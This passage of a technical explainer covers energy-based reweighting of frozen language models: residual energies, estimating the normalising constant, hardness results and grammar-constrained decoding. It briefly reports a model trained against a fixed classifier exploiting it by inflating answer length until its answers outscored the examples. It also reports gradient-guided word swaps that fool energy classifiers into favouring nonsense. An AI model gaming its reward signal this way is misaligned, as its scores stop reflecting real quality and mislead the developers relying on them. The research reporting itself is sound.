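Part of that drop comes from outside data, because RoBERTa-Large, a bidirectional model, had already trained on additional text before the researchers turned it into an energy function. The fairest comparison is between the 203-million-parameter bidirectional energy, which used no outside data, and the larger ordinary model. Both systems have about 400 million parameters in total, and perplexity was about 12.4 with the energy and 13.92 with the larger model. The causal energy barely beat the larger model, so most of the advantage came from reading the continuation in both directions. On fiction, the RoBERTa-Large energy lowered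 perplexity from 18.14 to about 15.2, while the larger ordinary model, at 18.24, did no better than the base.

The perplexities for models with an energy on whole continuations are estimates, because computing them exactly would require Z. The ranges in the table are bounds that Deng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 samples. At the fortieth token, where no later tokens remain, they could compute the exact value by trying every word in the vocabulary, and it agreed closely with the estimate. There is no such check for earlier positions.

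The researchers also asked crowd workers to choose the better of two continuations for 333 news prompts. A model won a prompt if more workers chose its continuation than the other. All the models in these comparisons had 12 layers.

| Energy added to the base model | Wins against the base model | Wins against the larger ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 53% | 50% |
| Bidirectional, 125 million | 56% | 58% |
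| RoBERTa-Large | 59% | 60% |

The wins for the bidirectional energies are modest but unlikely to be due to chance, while the causal energy's 53 per cent could easily be. Lower perplexity did not reliably mean better text, since the larger ordinary model won only 47 per cent of prompts against the base model even though its perplexity was almost two points lower. When workers compared real continuations with those of the best reweighted model, which had 24 layers, the real text won 55 per cent of the time.

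### What the classifier learns

Deng and colleagues warn that the training formula treats real and machine-written text symmetrically. A classifier can succeed by learning what good text looks like or by learning the base model's flaws, and the flaws are simpler. They conclude that the energy mostly lowers the probability of the base model's worst outputs. Most of the texts with the highest energies contained repeated phrases, which supports this conclusion.

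If the base model is poor, the classifier can identify machine-written text by its obvious mistakes, so it learns little about the difference between acceptable and excellent writing. It also learns any incidental difference between the base model's text and the text it is compared with. If a developer's examples of polite replies are longer than the base model's replies, the energy will favour length as well as politeness.

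In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) measured how well such classifiers work outside their training conditions. They first tested a causal classifier on text from a second generator with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. The classifier was right 92 per cent of the time on fiction, 88 per cent on news and 76 per cent on Wikipedia, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Using the generator's own probabilities to spot machine-written text gave accuracies of only 57, 51 and 51 per cent. The classifier therefore found flaws that the generator's probabilities did not reveal.

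Changing the generator's design lowered accuracy moderately. On Wikipedia text, a classifier trained against a small transformer was right 88 per cent of the time on text from that kind of model and 87 per cent on text from a convolutional network, an older design. A classifier trained against the convolutional network fell from 93 to 81 per cent when tested on text from the transformer. Changing the subject matter lowered accuracy more. A classifier trained on fiction was right only 64 per cent of the time on news and 59 per cent on Wikipedia. Training on several collections at once restored most of the accuracy.

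The hardest test changed both the generator and the type of text. A bidirectional classifier trained on all three collections had to recognise text from GPT-2, a family of models not represented in its training data. Its accuracy on unrestricted samples from the largest GPT-2 was 61 per cent, rising to 92 per cent after further training on text from the smallest. A developer who replaces the base model or moves to a new kind of prompt should therefore expect to retrain the energy.

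The energies were also sensitive to small edits. Bakhtin and colleagues used the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to each word, to find the replacements that would change the energy most. In one 40-token continuation from a language model, replacing five words with ill-fitting ones such as "Health" and "edited" lowered the energy from 0.77 to 0, although the result was nonsense. Replacing a few words of a real continuation raised its energy from 0.25 to 0.78. Even random text had lower energy than real text, because it does not resemble anything the base model writes.

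The base model compensates for many of these errors by assigning the text a low probability, as it did for the jumble of courteous words. The five replacements raised the continuation's perplexity under the language model from 21 to 117, so the product of the two scores is still lower for the edited text. A search for low energy alone, without the base probability, could settle on nonsense.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used a separate classifier, trained on text from other generators, to check whether reweighting improved the text. It misclassified 18 per cent of the base model's outputs as real text and 32 per cent of the reweighted model's, so at least some of what the energy had learned was not specific to one classifier.

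### Training on single tokens

Generating whole continuations for training is slow because the base model must write them one token at a time. An energy on next tokens needs much less computation, because one pass over a real text gives the base model's next-token distribution at every position, and a program can then draw machine-written alternatives for all positions at once. In *MonArc*, Klein describes a small personal experiment with this approach. Klein added an energy output to a 430-million-parameter model that had already been trained on 50 billion tokens, and replaced the usual training formula with one that also keeps Z close to 1. Over another 10 billion tokens, the combined model improved clearly while an ordinary model improved very slowly. Each training step took at least 2.3 times as long, and the language model was not frozen but continued to train alongside the energy. Klein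 recalls that noise-contrastive estimation gave similar results but could no longer find the data.

### Later uses of the method

The same method works for base models that do not write from left to right. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a frozen diffusion language model, which starts with every token hidden and fills in many at each step. The model predicts the hidden tokens independently, so those filled in at the same step may not fit together. An energy on the whole sequence can correct this. Training one by noise-contrastive estimation lowered the upper bound on perplexity on web text from 23.83 to 21.52. A next-token model of similar size reached a perplexity of 17.56.

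Xu and colleagues also obtained an energy without training a classifier, by using an existing next-token model to supply the target's log-probability. This lowered the bound to 20.49. The method works whenever a developer already has a model whose probabilities are closer to the target and can score finished text with it.

Most recent methods of this kind use the classifier to train the language model. A partial exception is *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), which also tests selecting among a frozen model's outputs. Its examples were answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children, and the contrasting answers came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifier used only eight measured properties of each answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, so a developer could inspect what it had learned.

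The classifier scored a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random GPT-OSS answer 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. The researchers then generated 16 GPT-OSS answers to each prompt and picked the one the classifier scored highest. A judge model preferred this answer to a random other candidate in only 58 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Wiliński and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how similar the 16 candidates were. Ranking several answers from the same source, as steering a frozen model requires, is also harder than telling two sources apart.

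Another experiment shows how such a classifier can become outdated. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to raise a fixed classifier's score. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be examples. By the end, the classifier usually scored the model's answers above the examples. When the researchers regularly retrained the classifier on the model's new answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

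According to Wiliński and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) tried to keep the classifier from relying on signs of machine authorship. They compared a model's outputs before and after training on the examples. Both sets were machine-written, so the difference between them was more likely to reflect the examples' desirable qualities.

### Learning from preference pairs

Developers often have judgments about which of two responses is better instead of examples to imitate. The usual way to turn these judgments into a reward r is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

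1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Training fits the reward function to make the observed judgments as probable as possible. The energy is −r(x)/β, as for any other reward. With β = 1, an energy gap of 2.30 means people prefer the lower-energy response 91 per cent of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. *BSO* (2026) writes the reward as β log(P*(x)/P(x)) + β log Z, where Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so the subtraction cancels the Z term. Training therefore never needs Z, but it also cannot determine the energy's overall level for any prompt. This means energies can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. An energy of 1 for an answer to one question and 3 for an answer to another does not show that the first answer is better, so a single cut-off for all prompts would be unreliable.

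Preference training also does not directly use the base model. The responses in each pair can come from people or other models, and the energy reflects what judges liked about those responses. It may not correct the flaws of the base model it later steers, and during training it is never tested on text unlike the responses that judges compared.

Learning from preferences and learning from human-written examples generally lead to different energies. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin et al., 2026) shows that reweighting with a preference reward reproduces the distribution of human responses only if the reward equals β log(D(x)/P(x)) plus a constant for each prompt, where D is now the distribution of human responses. Apart from the constant, this reward is −β times the energy that a perfect classifier would learn by distinguishing human text from base-model text. A reward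 can fail this condition even if it predicts every human preference correctly.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether actual preferences come close to meeting this condition. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on a different collection of human-written answers, and scored responses by how much more probable each copy made them than the original model did. These scores ranked human answers above the original model's answers in nearly every pair. But they only weakly predicted which response people preferred in three sets of human preference judgments. Among responses of similar length, the scores did no better than chance or tended to favor the rejected response.

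If the base model already wrote exactly as people do, a perfect classifier would give every response the same energy, and reweighting would change nothing. A preference energy would still favour the responses people like best, so it would move the output away from how people write unless they liked all responses equally.

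## The normalising constant: when it is needed and how it is estimated

Preference training determines an energy only up to a constant for each prompt. The normalising constant Z absorbs that constant, so a developer can often use the energy without computing Z, but needs Z to report a probability or a perplexity. How hard Z is to estimate depends mainly on how much the importance weights vary among the texts the base model produces.

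### The size of the sum

For an energy on next tokens, Z is a sum over the vocabulary at each step. With the 50,096-entry vocabulary that Deng and colleagues used, a 40-token continuation takes 40 such sums, about two million terms. These sums take little compute if the energy network scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, as a language model does. If the network has to read each candidate token separately, every step takes 50,096 passes.

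For an energy on whole continuations, the sum has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. But Z is also the average weight of the base model's texts, so a sample may still give a good estimate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z depends only on the distribution of rewards among the base model's responses. In the two-token example, we can calculate Z knowing only that 70 per cent of responses have a weight of 0.1 and 30 per cent have a weight of 1.

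### Which tasks need Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from any ratio between two of them.

| Task | Is Z necessary? |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | No |
| Picking from a finished set of responses in proportion to weight | No |
| Training an energy on preference pairs | No |
| Reporting the probability of a response | Yes |
| Computing perplexity | Yes, as log Z |
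| Comparing target probabilities across prompts | Yes, for each prompt |
| Choosing the energy that better predicts real text | Yes, for each energy |
| Measuring the KL divergence between a model and the target | Yes, as log Z |

Deng and colleagues generate text by picking from a finished set. They draw n continuations from the base model and choose continuation i with probability

exp(−E(xᵢ)) / (exp(−E(x₁)) + … + exp(−E(xₙ)))

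The denominator has only n terms, so a program can compute it exactly. More generally, *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) notes that a sampling algorithm does not need Z if multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change what the algorithm does.

Comparisons across prompts require Z. In the earlier example of two prompts with the same tenfold penalty on endings in A, Z is 0.37 for the first prompt and 0.91 for the second. A response ending in B has an energy of 0 in both cases, but its probability rises 2.7-fold after the first prompt and only 1.1-fold after the second.

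Perplexity is not very sensitive to errors in Z because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. For a 40-token continuation, averaging divides an error in log Z by 40, so an estimate of Z that is wrong by a factor of two changes perplexity by less than 2 per cent. The same error would double or halve the reported probability of a response.

The classifiers described in the previous section would make Z equal 1 for every prompt if training were perfect. Deng and colleagues estimate Z anyway, because they cannot guarantee perfect training.

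### Estimating Z from samples

The simplest method draws n texts from the base model and averages their weights. The estimate is correct on average for any n. Its typical relative error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the weights divided by Z², so the error does not depend directly on the number of possible texts. In the two-token example V is 1.24, so 100 samples give an error of about 11 per cent and 10,000 give about 1 per cent.

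For a hard rule, Z is the share p of the base model's texts that obey the rule, and V is (1 − p)/p. GPT-2 used the word "amazing" in 4,600 of a million texts, so estimating Z for that rule to within 10 per cent would take about 22,000 texts.

Another way to estimate Z is importance sampling, which draws texts from a different distribution q and averages the ratio P(x)exp(−E(x))/q(x). This requires that q can produce every text the target can. If q were the target itself, every ratio would equal Z (for AA in the example, 0.045/0.122 = 0.37), and one text would be enough. Using a q that is closer to the target than the base model is therefore reduces the error.

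A rough estimate of Z is sometimes good enough. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes training a model toward a reweighted target with a separate estimate of Z for each problem. Estimating Z from 128 base samples per problem gave no clear advantage over using 4. Errors in these estimates may average out over many training problems, but not when a developer reports the probability of one response.

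### The logarithm of an estimate is too low

Computing perplexity requires log Z. The logarithm of the sample average underestimates log Z on average, because the logarithm flattens as Z grows, so an underestimate of Z lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

In the two-token example, the estimate of log Z from one sample is −2.30 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Its average is −1.61, which is below the true value of log 0.37, or −0.99. With two samples, the average rises to −1.38.

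Deng and colleagues use the pattern of this error to bracket the true value. Let Tₙ be the logarithm of the average of n weights. For large n, its average is close to log Z − c/n, where c is V/2. Tₙ therefore serves as a lower estimate, and the upper estimate is

(2n − 1)Tₙ − 2(n − 1)Tₙ₋₁

Substituting log Z − c/n for Tₙ, and the matching expression for Tₙ₋₁, into the upper estimate gives log Z plus an error of −c(2n − 1)/n + 2c, which simplifies to c/n. The upper estimate is therefore too high by about as much as the lower one is too low. In the example with n = 2, the upper estimate averages −0.91, just above the true value of −0.99.

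Deng and colleagues print Z between the two estimates in Theorem 2 where they mean log Z. The inequalities apply to averages over many repetitions, and they hold only once n is large enough. The theorem does not show how to determine how large n must be.

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the upper estimate became very stable beyond 20,000 samples. The best energy function trained without outside data had an estimated perplexity of 12.38 to 12.42 on news. Over 40 tokens, that range corresponds to a gap of about 0.13 in log Z, or 14 per cent in Z. They warn that the estimates may be biased even when the gap between them closes.

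### Rare texts with large weights

Suppose that one in a million of a base model's texts has a weight of ten million and the rest have a weight of 1. Z is then 11 and log Z is 2.4. In 99.9 per cent of attempts, a developer who draws 1,000 texts will see only weights of 1. The lower and upper estimates of log Z will then both be exactly 0, and their agreement will make the answer look precise.

A small β, which makes rewards count for more relative to the base model, can produce such weights. Matrenok and colleagues analyse the case where rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The weight is exp(r/β), and its product with the normal density, which is proportional to exp(−r²/2), peaks at r = 1/β. At β = 0.1, the texts that contribute most to Z therefore have rewards ten standard deviations above the mean. The base model produces a reward that high about once in 10²³ draws.

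Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. At β = 1, V is only 1.7, and 1,000 samples give an error of about 4 per cent. A real reward model's scores are unlikely to follow the bell curve that far out, so the figure of 10⁴⁰ only illustrates the problem. But the rewards in their experiments did have a tail of rare high values.

### Bounds that use an exact sample

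*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower and an upper bound on log Z that hold for any number of samples. The upper bound requires a text drawn exactly from the target distribution.

The bounds are easiest to derive with a single text. Rearranging the formula for the target shows that the weight of x is Z · P*(x)/P(x). Averaging its logarithm gives

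- log Z − KL(P‖P*) if x comes from the base model
- log Z + KL(P*‖P) if x comes from the target

KL divergence is never negative, so the base model's texts give a lower bound on the log of the normalising constant, and the target's texts give an upper bound. In the two-token example, the bounds are −1.61 and −0.44.

The lower bound is the average of the logarithm of the mean weight of K texts drawn from the base model. The upper bound is the same average, but with one of the K texts drawn from the target instead. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. In the example, they are −1.38 and −0.68 with two texts. Deng and colleagues' upper estimate of −0.91 is closer to the true value, but it is not guaranteed to be above log Z when n is small.

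The guarantee matters for the one-in-a-million texts. An exact target sample is one of these texts ten times out of eleven, so with 1,000 texts the lower bound is about 0 and the upper bound about 8.4. The wide gap shows that the estimate is unreliable. Both bounds are averages, so a developer has to repeat the calculation to estimate them.

The exact sample can be hard to obtain. Sandbank's keep-or-discard procedure provides one if no weight exceeds 1, but it may take very many drafts. Exact samples are easier to obtain in some tasks, such as infilling, where a model has to write a passage that leads into given closing words. Zhao and colleagues let the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last ten as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending.

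The main test of the bounds used a small story-writing model and the opening "Once upon a time, there was a". The target allowed only stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Drawing one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of drafts. The lower bound from plain base samples generally failed because none of the sampled stories qualified, which made the average weight 0.

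Zhao and colleagues then trained a network to estimate how promising each partial story was. A particle method, which copies promising partial texts and drops others, eventually produced tight bounds when the base model alone chose the next tokens. When the network adjusted those choices, the bounds were tight with far fewer samples, whether or not the method copied and dropped texts.

Estimates of log Z also make it possible to measure how far any trained model q is from the target:

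KL(q‖P*) = (average under q of log( q(x) / (P(x)exp(−E(x))) )) + log Z

For a target that weighted each story by its probability of being toxic, Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The divergence from the target was 0.98 nats for PPO and 1.11 for their method. In the other direction, from the target to the model, it was 1.32 for PPO and 1.07 for their method. A high value in this second direction can mean that a model neglects some of the texts the target favours. Without log Z, they could have ranked the models in each direction but not measured how close any of them was to the target.

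### Avoiding the estimate

A developer can also choose an energy whose Z has a simple formula. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards were. Averaging exp(u/β) over that interval gives

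Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 for every prompt. Using quantiles changes the target, however, because a quantile depends only on a response's rank. A response slightly better than the runner-up gets the same energy as one that is far better. The developer must also estimate the quantiles from sampled responses, so some sampling error moves from Z to the energy. Matrenok and colleagues used the method to train models and found that performance improved with more sampled responses.

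Another option is to train a network to predict Z from the prompt. In *FlowRL* (2025), the network's input is the average of the language model's final-layer representations of the prompt tokens. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) also learns Z, and contrasts this with an earlier method that estimates Z from the current batch of responses. Both papers learn Z while training a new model q to match the target. If q matched the target perfectly, log P(x) − E(x) − log q(x) would equal log Z for every text. When the match is imperfect, this value varies between texts, so the reliability of the learned Z depends on how well the training worked.

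### Constraints that are hard to satisfy

No method can efficiently handle every combination of base model and energy. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove this for a task easier than sampling from the target, which is to produce a single text that obeys a hard rule and has positive probability under the base model.

Their Theorem 1 concerns texts of D bits and the rule that the number of 1s must be even. The base model chooses each of the first D − 1 bits by a fair coin toss. It then chooses the last bit to make the number of 1s odd, which breaks the rule, unless the first D − 1 bits match one secret string, in which case it makes the number even. If D is 4 and the secret string is 011, the only text the model can produce that obeys the rule is 0110.

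The algorithm can get information about the base model only by choosing an opening and requesting the next bit. A wrong guess at the secret rules out only that guess, so the algorithm has to try the 2^(D−1) candidates one by one. Botta and colleagues state that the expected number of queries is at least 2^(D−1), but this bound is too high by a factor of two, because a search in random order would find the secret after about half that many on average. The growth is still exponential, and at D = 40 the search would take about 275 billion queries on average.

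Z is easy to compute in this construction. The base model has 2^(D−1) equally likely outputs, and exactly one obeys the rule, so Z is 1/2^(D−1). This value is the same for every secret, so knowing it does not help the algorithm find the permitted text.

Theorem 2 shows that a task can be hard even when the base model is fully known and as simple as a series of fair coin tosses. It relies on the knapsack problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given total. Each text is a string of bits, where each bit marks whether one number is included, and the rule permits only texts whose included numbers add up to the total. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and a total of 17, the permitted texts are 0011 and 1101.

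Checking whether a text is permitted takes only addition, but a fast method that always found a permitted text would solve the knapsack problem. That problem is NP-hard, though only when the numbers can be very large. A fast solution would give fast solutions to a vast range of other problems, and none is known. Computing Z here is also hard, because deciding whether Z is above 0 answers the knapsack question. In the small example, Z is 2/16.

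*Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (2012) considers weights on the closed loops through a set of points. It shows that computing Z exactly is NP-hard even if loops are easy to sample uniformly at random. A base model that is easy to sample from therefore does not make an exact Z easy to compute, though the paper also approximates Z by sampling.

Generating text can also require more lookups when the values are approximate. Golowich and colleagues consider a program that can look up the average weight of the completions of any partial response. If the values are exact, the program can draw an n-bit text from the target with n lookups. Golowich and colleagues prove that some targets require close to n² lookups if the values may be wrong by a constant factor.

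### When no algorithm can compute Z

Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models*, prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. They assume that texts can be of any length and that the energy network can perform any computation a computer can. They show that a transformer with unlimited numerical precision and modified positional encodings meets the second assumption. A program can still compute any single text's score quickly, and Z is finite.

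The construction starts from any computer program M that takes no input. Each text of n bits gets a score of (1/3)^(n+1). There are 2ⁿ texts of n bits, so these scores add up to 1 over all lengths. If M eventually stops, the text that records its complete run gets an additional score of k. It is easy to check whether a text is this record. Z, the sum of all the scores, is therefore 1 + k if M eventually stops and 1 if it runs forever.

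An algorithm that computed Z for every such energy would determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1937. Approximating Z does not help, because k can be large enough that even a rough estimate would reveal whether the program stops. Lin and McCarthy show that randomised algorithms cannot guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor either. So no general procedure can decide which of two such energies predicts real text better.

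A program could add up the scores of longer and longer texts, and the total would approach Z. But the program could never determine how much was still missing, because the record of M might be longer than any text scored so far.

Lin and McCarthy also identify cases where Z is computable. One is when text length is limited, which makes the sum finite. Another is when some ordinary, normalised model gives every text a probability at least as high as its score. A residual energy that is never negative meets this condition, because P(x)exp(−E(x)) is then at most P(x).

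The same reasoning covers any energy with a known lower limit. If E(x) is at least −m for every text, no weight exceeds exp(m), and

Z = Σ P(x) exp(−E(x)) ≤ exp(m) · Σ P(x) = exp(m)

So Z is finite, and a program can compute it to any accuracy by adding up the terms for short texts until the base model's remaining probability, multiplied by exp(m), is small enough. This argument does not apply to Lin and McCarthy's construction, because no one can calculate a lower limit in advance for every program M.

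If the energy has no lower limit, Z can be infinite. For example, if a base model stops after each token with probability 1/2 and every token lowers the energy by 1, texts of n tokens have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ and a weight of eⁿ, so they contribute (e/2)ⁿ to Z. Since e/2 is about 1.36, the contributions grow with length and no target distribution exists. A developer can prevent this by limiting the energy network's output or the length of the text.

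### Ordinary cases

A computable Z can still be impractical to estimate. Lin and McCarthy note that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can guarantee a good approximation in reasonable time for all expressive energies on texts of limited length. This worst-case result doesn't show that a particular politeness or toxicity energy will be hard to normalise.

The spread of the energies is a more useful guide to how many samples are needed. If all the energies lie within a range R, then V is at most exp(R)/4, regardless of the base model or the length of the texts. About 3,700 samples are enough to estimate Z to within 10 per cent when R is 5, but guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 12 billion when R is 20. Botta and colleagues' hard rules have an infinite range, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

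The number of samples needed may be much smaller than the guarantee, because V also depends on how often the base model produces the texts with large weights. In the two-token example, R is 2.30 and the limit on V is 2.5, about twice the true value of 1.24. But a developer cannot safely rely on the V measured in a sample, because a sample that misses the rare texts with large weights will make V look small.

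## Turning a whole-response energy into next-token probabilities

An energy on whole responses can score only finished text, but a language model has to pick each token before the rest of the text exists. The lookahead value scores a partial response by the average weight of the finished responses that the base model would write from it. A program with this value for every partial response could sample exactly from the target distribution one token at a time, without discarding any drafts. Computing the value is as hard as computing Z, so developers approximate it, learn it or leave it out.

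### The exact rule

Let s be a partial response, v a candidate for the next token, and sv the partial response with v added. The lookahead value of s is

L(s) = Σ P(c | s) exp(−E(sc)), summed over all completions c

Under the target distribution, the probability that a response begins with s is the sum of P(s) P(c | s) exp(−E(sc)) / Z over all completions, which equals P(s) L(s) / Z. Likewise, a response begins with sv with probability P(sv) L(sv) / Z. Dividing the probability for sv by the probability for s cancels Z and gives the steered next-token probability:

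P*(v | s) = P(v | s) · L(sv) / L(s)

The steered probability of a token after a prefix s is its base probability times the lookahead value after the token, divided by the lookahead value before it. A token becomes more likely if the responses that usually follow it have higher weights than the responses that usually follow s.

The value before a token is the average of the values after it, weighted by the base probabilities:

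L(s) = Σ P(v | s) L(sv), summed over the vocabulary

Dividing by L(s) therefore just normalises the probabilities, so a program needs only the lookahead values after each candidate token. Multiplying all of those values by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhao and colleagues call the lookahead values optimal twist functions. They prove that these functions reproduce the target's probabilities for partial responses, and they derive the same recursion.

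L equals Z before the first token and exp(−E(x)) for a finished response. When the steered probabilities are multiplied along a whole response, each intermediate value of L appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave P(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z.

In the two-token example, responses ending in A have a weight of 0.1. After an opening A, the base model writes another A with probability 0.9, so the lookahead value is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. After an opening B, the lookahead value is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The value before the first token is Z = 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.37. The exact rule gives an opening A a probability of 0.5 × 0.19 / 0.37 ≈ 0.257.

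### Local reweighting

Local reweighting applies the penalty to the second token, where it falls, and normalises each step separately.

| | Exact rule | Local reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| A as first token | 0.257 | 0.5 |
| A after A | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| A after B | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Responses ending in A | 19% | 28% |

The two methods give the same probabilities for the second token and differ only on the first. Local reweighting picks A as the first token half the time, which gives AA a probability of 0.237, almost twice its target of 0.122.

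Local reweighting divides by 0.19 for responses that open with A and by 0.55 for those that open with B, whereas the target divides by 0.37 for both. As a result, responses that open with A are 1.95 times as likely as they should be, and those that open with B are 0.67 times as likely. Local reweighting would be exact if both openings had the same lookahead value. The error grows as the lookahead values differ more, which is also when looking ahead is most useful.

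A penalty tuned on whole responses can lose its intended effect this way. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) choose the size of a harm penalty to keep average harm under the target distribution within a limit. They say the penalty can be interpreted as enforcing that limit in methods that sample complete responses. They call the same penalty a heuristic in token-by-token methods, because those methods do not match the exact next-token probabilities.

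### Every energy has a next-token model

The chain rule factors any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities, so the target distribution must have them too. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) work out how to convert between whole-response energies and next-token probabilities, in both directions, for responses up to a fixed maximum length in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*.

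A next-token model gives each candidate token a score, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. A program can convert an energy into such a model by working backward from the end of the response. Each token's score is its own contribution plus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores at the next position. For a reweighted base model, a token's contribution is its log probability under the base model minus its energy. If the energy does not split into contributions from single tokens, all of it can be assigned to the last token.

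In the example, the exponentiated scores after A are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, which sum to 0.19. After B they are 0.05 and 0.5, which sum to 0.55. One position earlier, the exponentiated scores are 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 for A and 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.37, gives 0.257 and 0.743, the same probabilities as the exact rule.

Converting a next-token model into an energy is simpler. The program subtracts the logarithm of the sum at the next position from each token's score. No step depends on the result of another, so the amount of computation is proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the response. Converting in the opposite direction takes computation that scales as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length.

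The conversion takes a lot of computation because each lookahead value L(s) is a normalising constant, the Z of the original prompt followed by s. Every result about the difficulty of computing Z therefore applies to lookahead values too, including the cases where finding even one permitted text takes an exponential search.

So a next-token model can represent any target that gives every response a positive probability, but deriving that model from the energy alone takes too much computation. A developer who has samples from the target can avoid this computation by training on them. Blondel and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training on such samples has the same best possible loss as training a whole-response energy, provided that both models are flexible enough. The next-token model learns the lookahead values without anyone computing them explicitly. In tests on very small models,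 where Z could be computed exactly, both kinds of model reached the same loss. This is of limited use for steering a frozen model, because the developer is trying to get samples from the target in the first place.

The same paper shows that if every next-token score is within ε of its exact value, the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the target is at most 2Tε for responses of up to T tokens. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.8 nats for 40 tokens and 20 nats for 1,000.

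Blondel and colleagues also point out that an energy network can read a finished response in both directions, while a next-token model can use only the preceding text. From that text, it must estimate both how good the next token is and how good everything after it is likely to be. They leave open how much harder this is to learn. In the experiments by Deng and others, reading in both directions accounted for most of the improvement.

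### Hard rules enforced one token at a time

Local reweighting is most common for hard rules, such as requiring that the output be valid program code. At each step, a parser finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid completion. The decoder masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

Masking can save a lot of computation. Botta and colleagues consider a base model that writes D fair coin tosses and a rule that permits only the string of all zeros. Drawing whole strings until one is valid takes 2ᴰ · D calls to the model on average. Using a perfect checker to reject bad tokens as they appear reduces the average to 2D calls. For 20 tosses, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

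But their Proposition 2 shows that a perfect checker does not produce the right distribution. Suppose the rule is now that the string must contain at least one 0. The checker accepts every token before the last, because a 0 could still come. If all the earlier tokens are 1s, it forces the last to be 0. With three tosses, seven strings are valid and each should have probability 1/7. Masking gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and each of the other six 1/8. The distortion in this example shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. With ten tosses, it shifts only about 0.1 per cent of the probability.

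The error from masking can be very large. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammar that permits the string 00000 and all sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through this case for a base model that chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at every position. Each of the 17 permitted strings should have probability 1/17. Masking allows either digit at the start but forces four more zeros after an initial 0, so 00000 appears half the time.

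The exact rule corrects this. The unconstrained model would finish a valid string with probability 1/16 after an opening 0 and with probability 1 after an opening 1. The probability of opening with 0 is therefore (1/16) / (1/16 + 1), or 1/17.

Park and colleagues tested the grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90 per cent of the model's strings ended in 1 without the grammar, but only 30 per cent did with masking. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and the grammar forced every string that started with 0 to become 00000. Masking guaranteed that the output obeyed the grammar but made the model much worse at following the prompt. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this as a general pattern in which masking makes the model commit to an opening even when its most probable continuations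 are all errors, and so amplifies texts that are unlikely under the base model.

For a hard rule, the lookahead value is the probability that the base model will finish the text validly. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality and observe that masking replaces every positive value with 1, so it treats a text with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending validly the same as one that is certain to.

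Their remedy, ASAp, improves the estimates as it samples. It starts with a value of 1 for every partial text that the grammar permits, so it draws the first sample just as masking would. It then recalculates the value of each opening of that sample as the average of the values one token later, counting forbidden tokens as 0. Suppose the first sample in the coin-toss case is 00000. The value of 0000 falls to 1/2, because the model would have written a forbidden 1 half the time. The value of 000 falls to 1/4, and that of 0 to 1/16. The second sample then starts with 0 with probability 1/17, which is already correct. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them, as long as the base model's texts always end.

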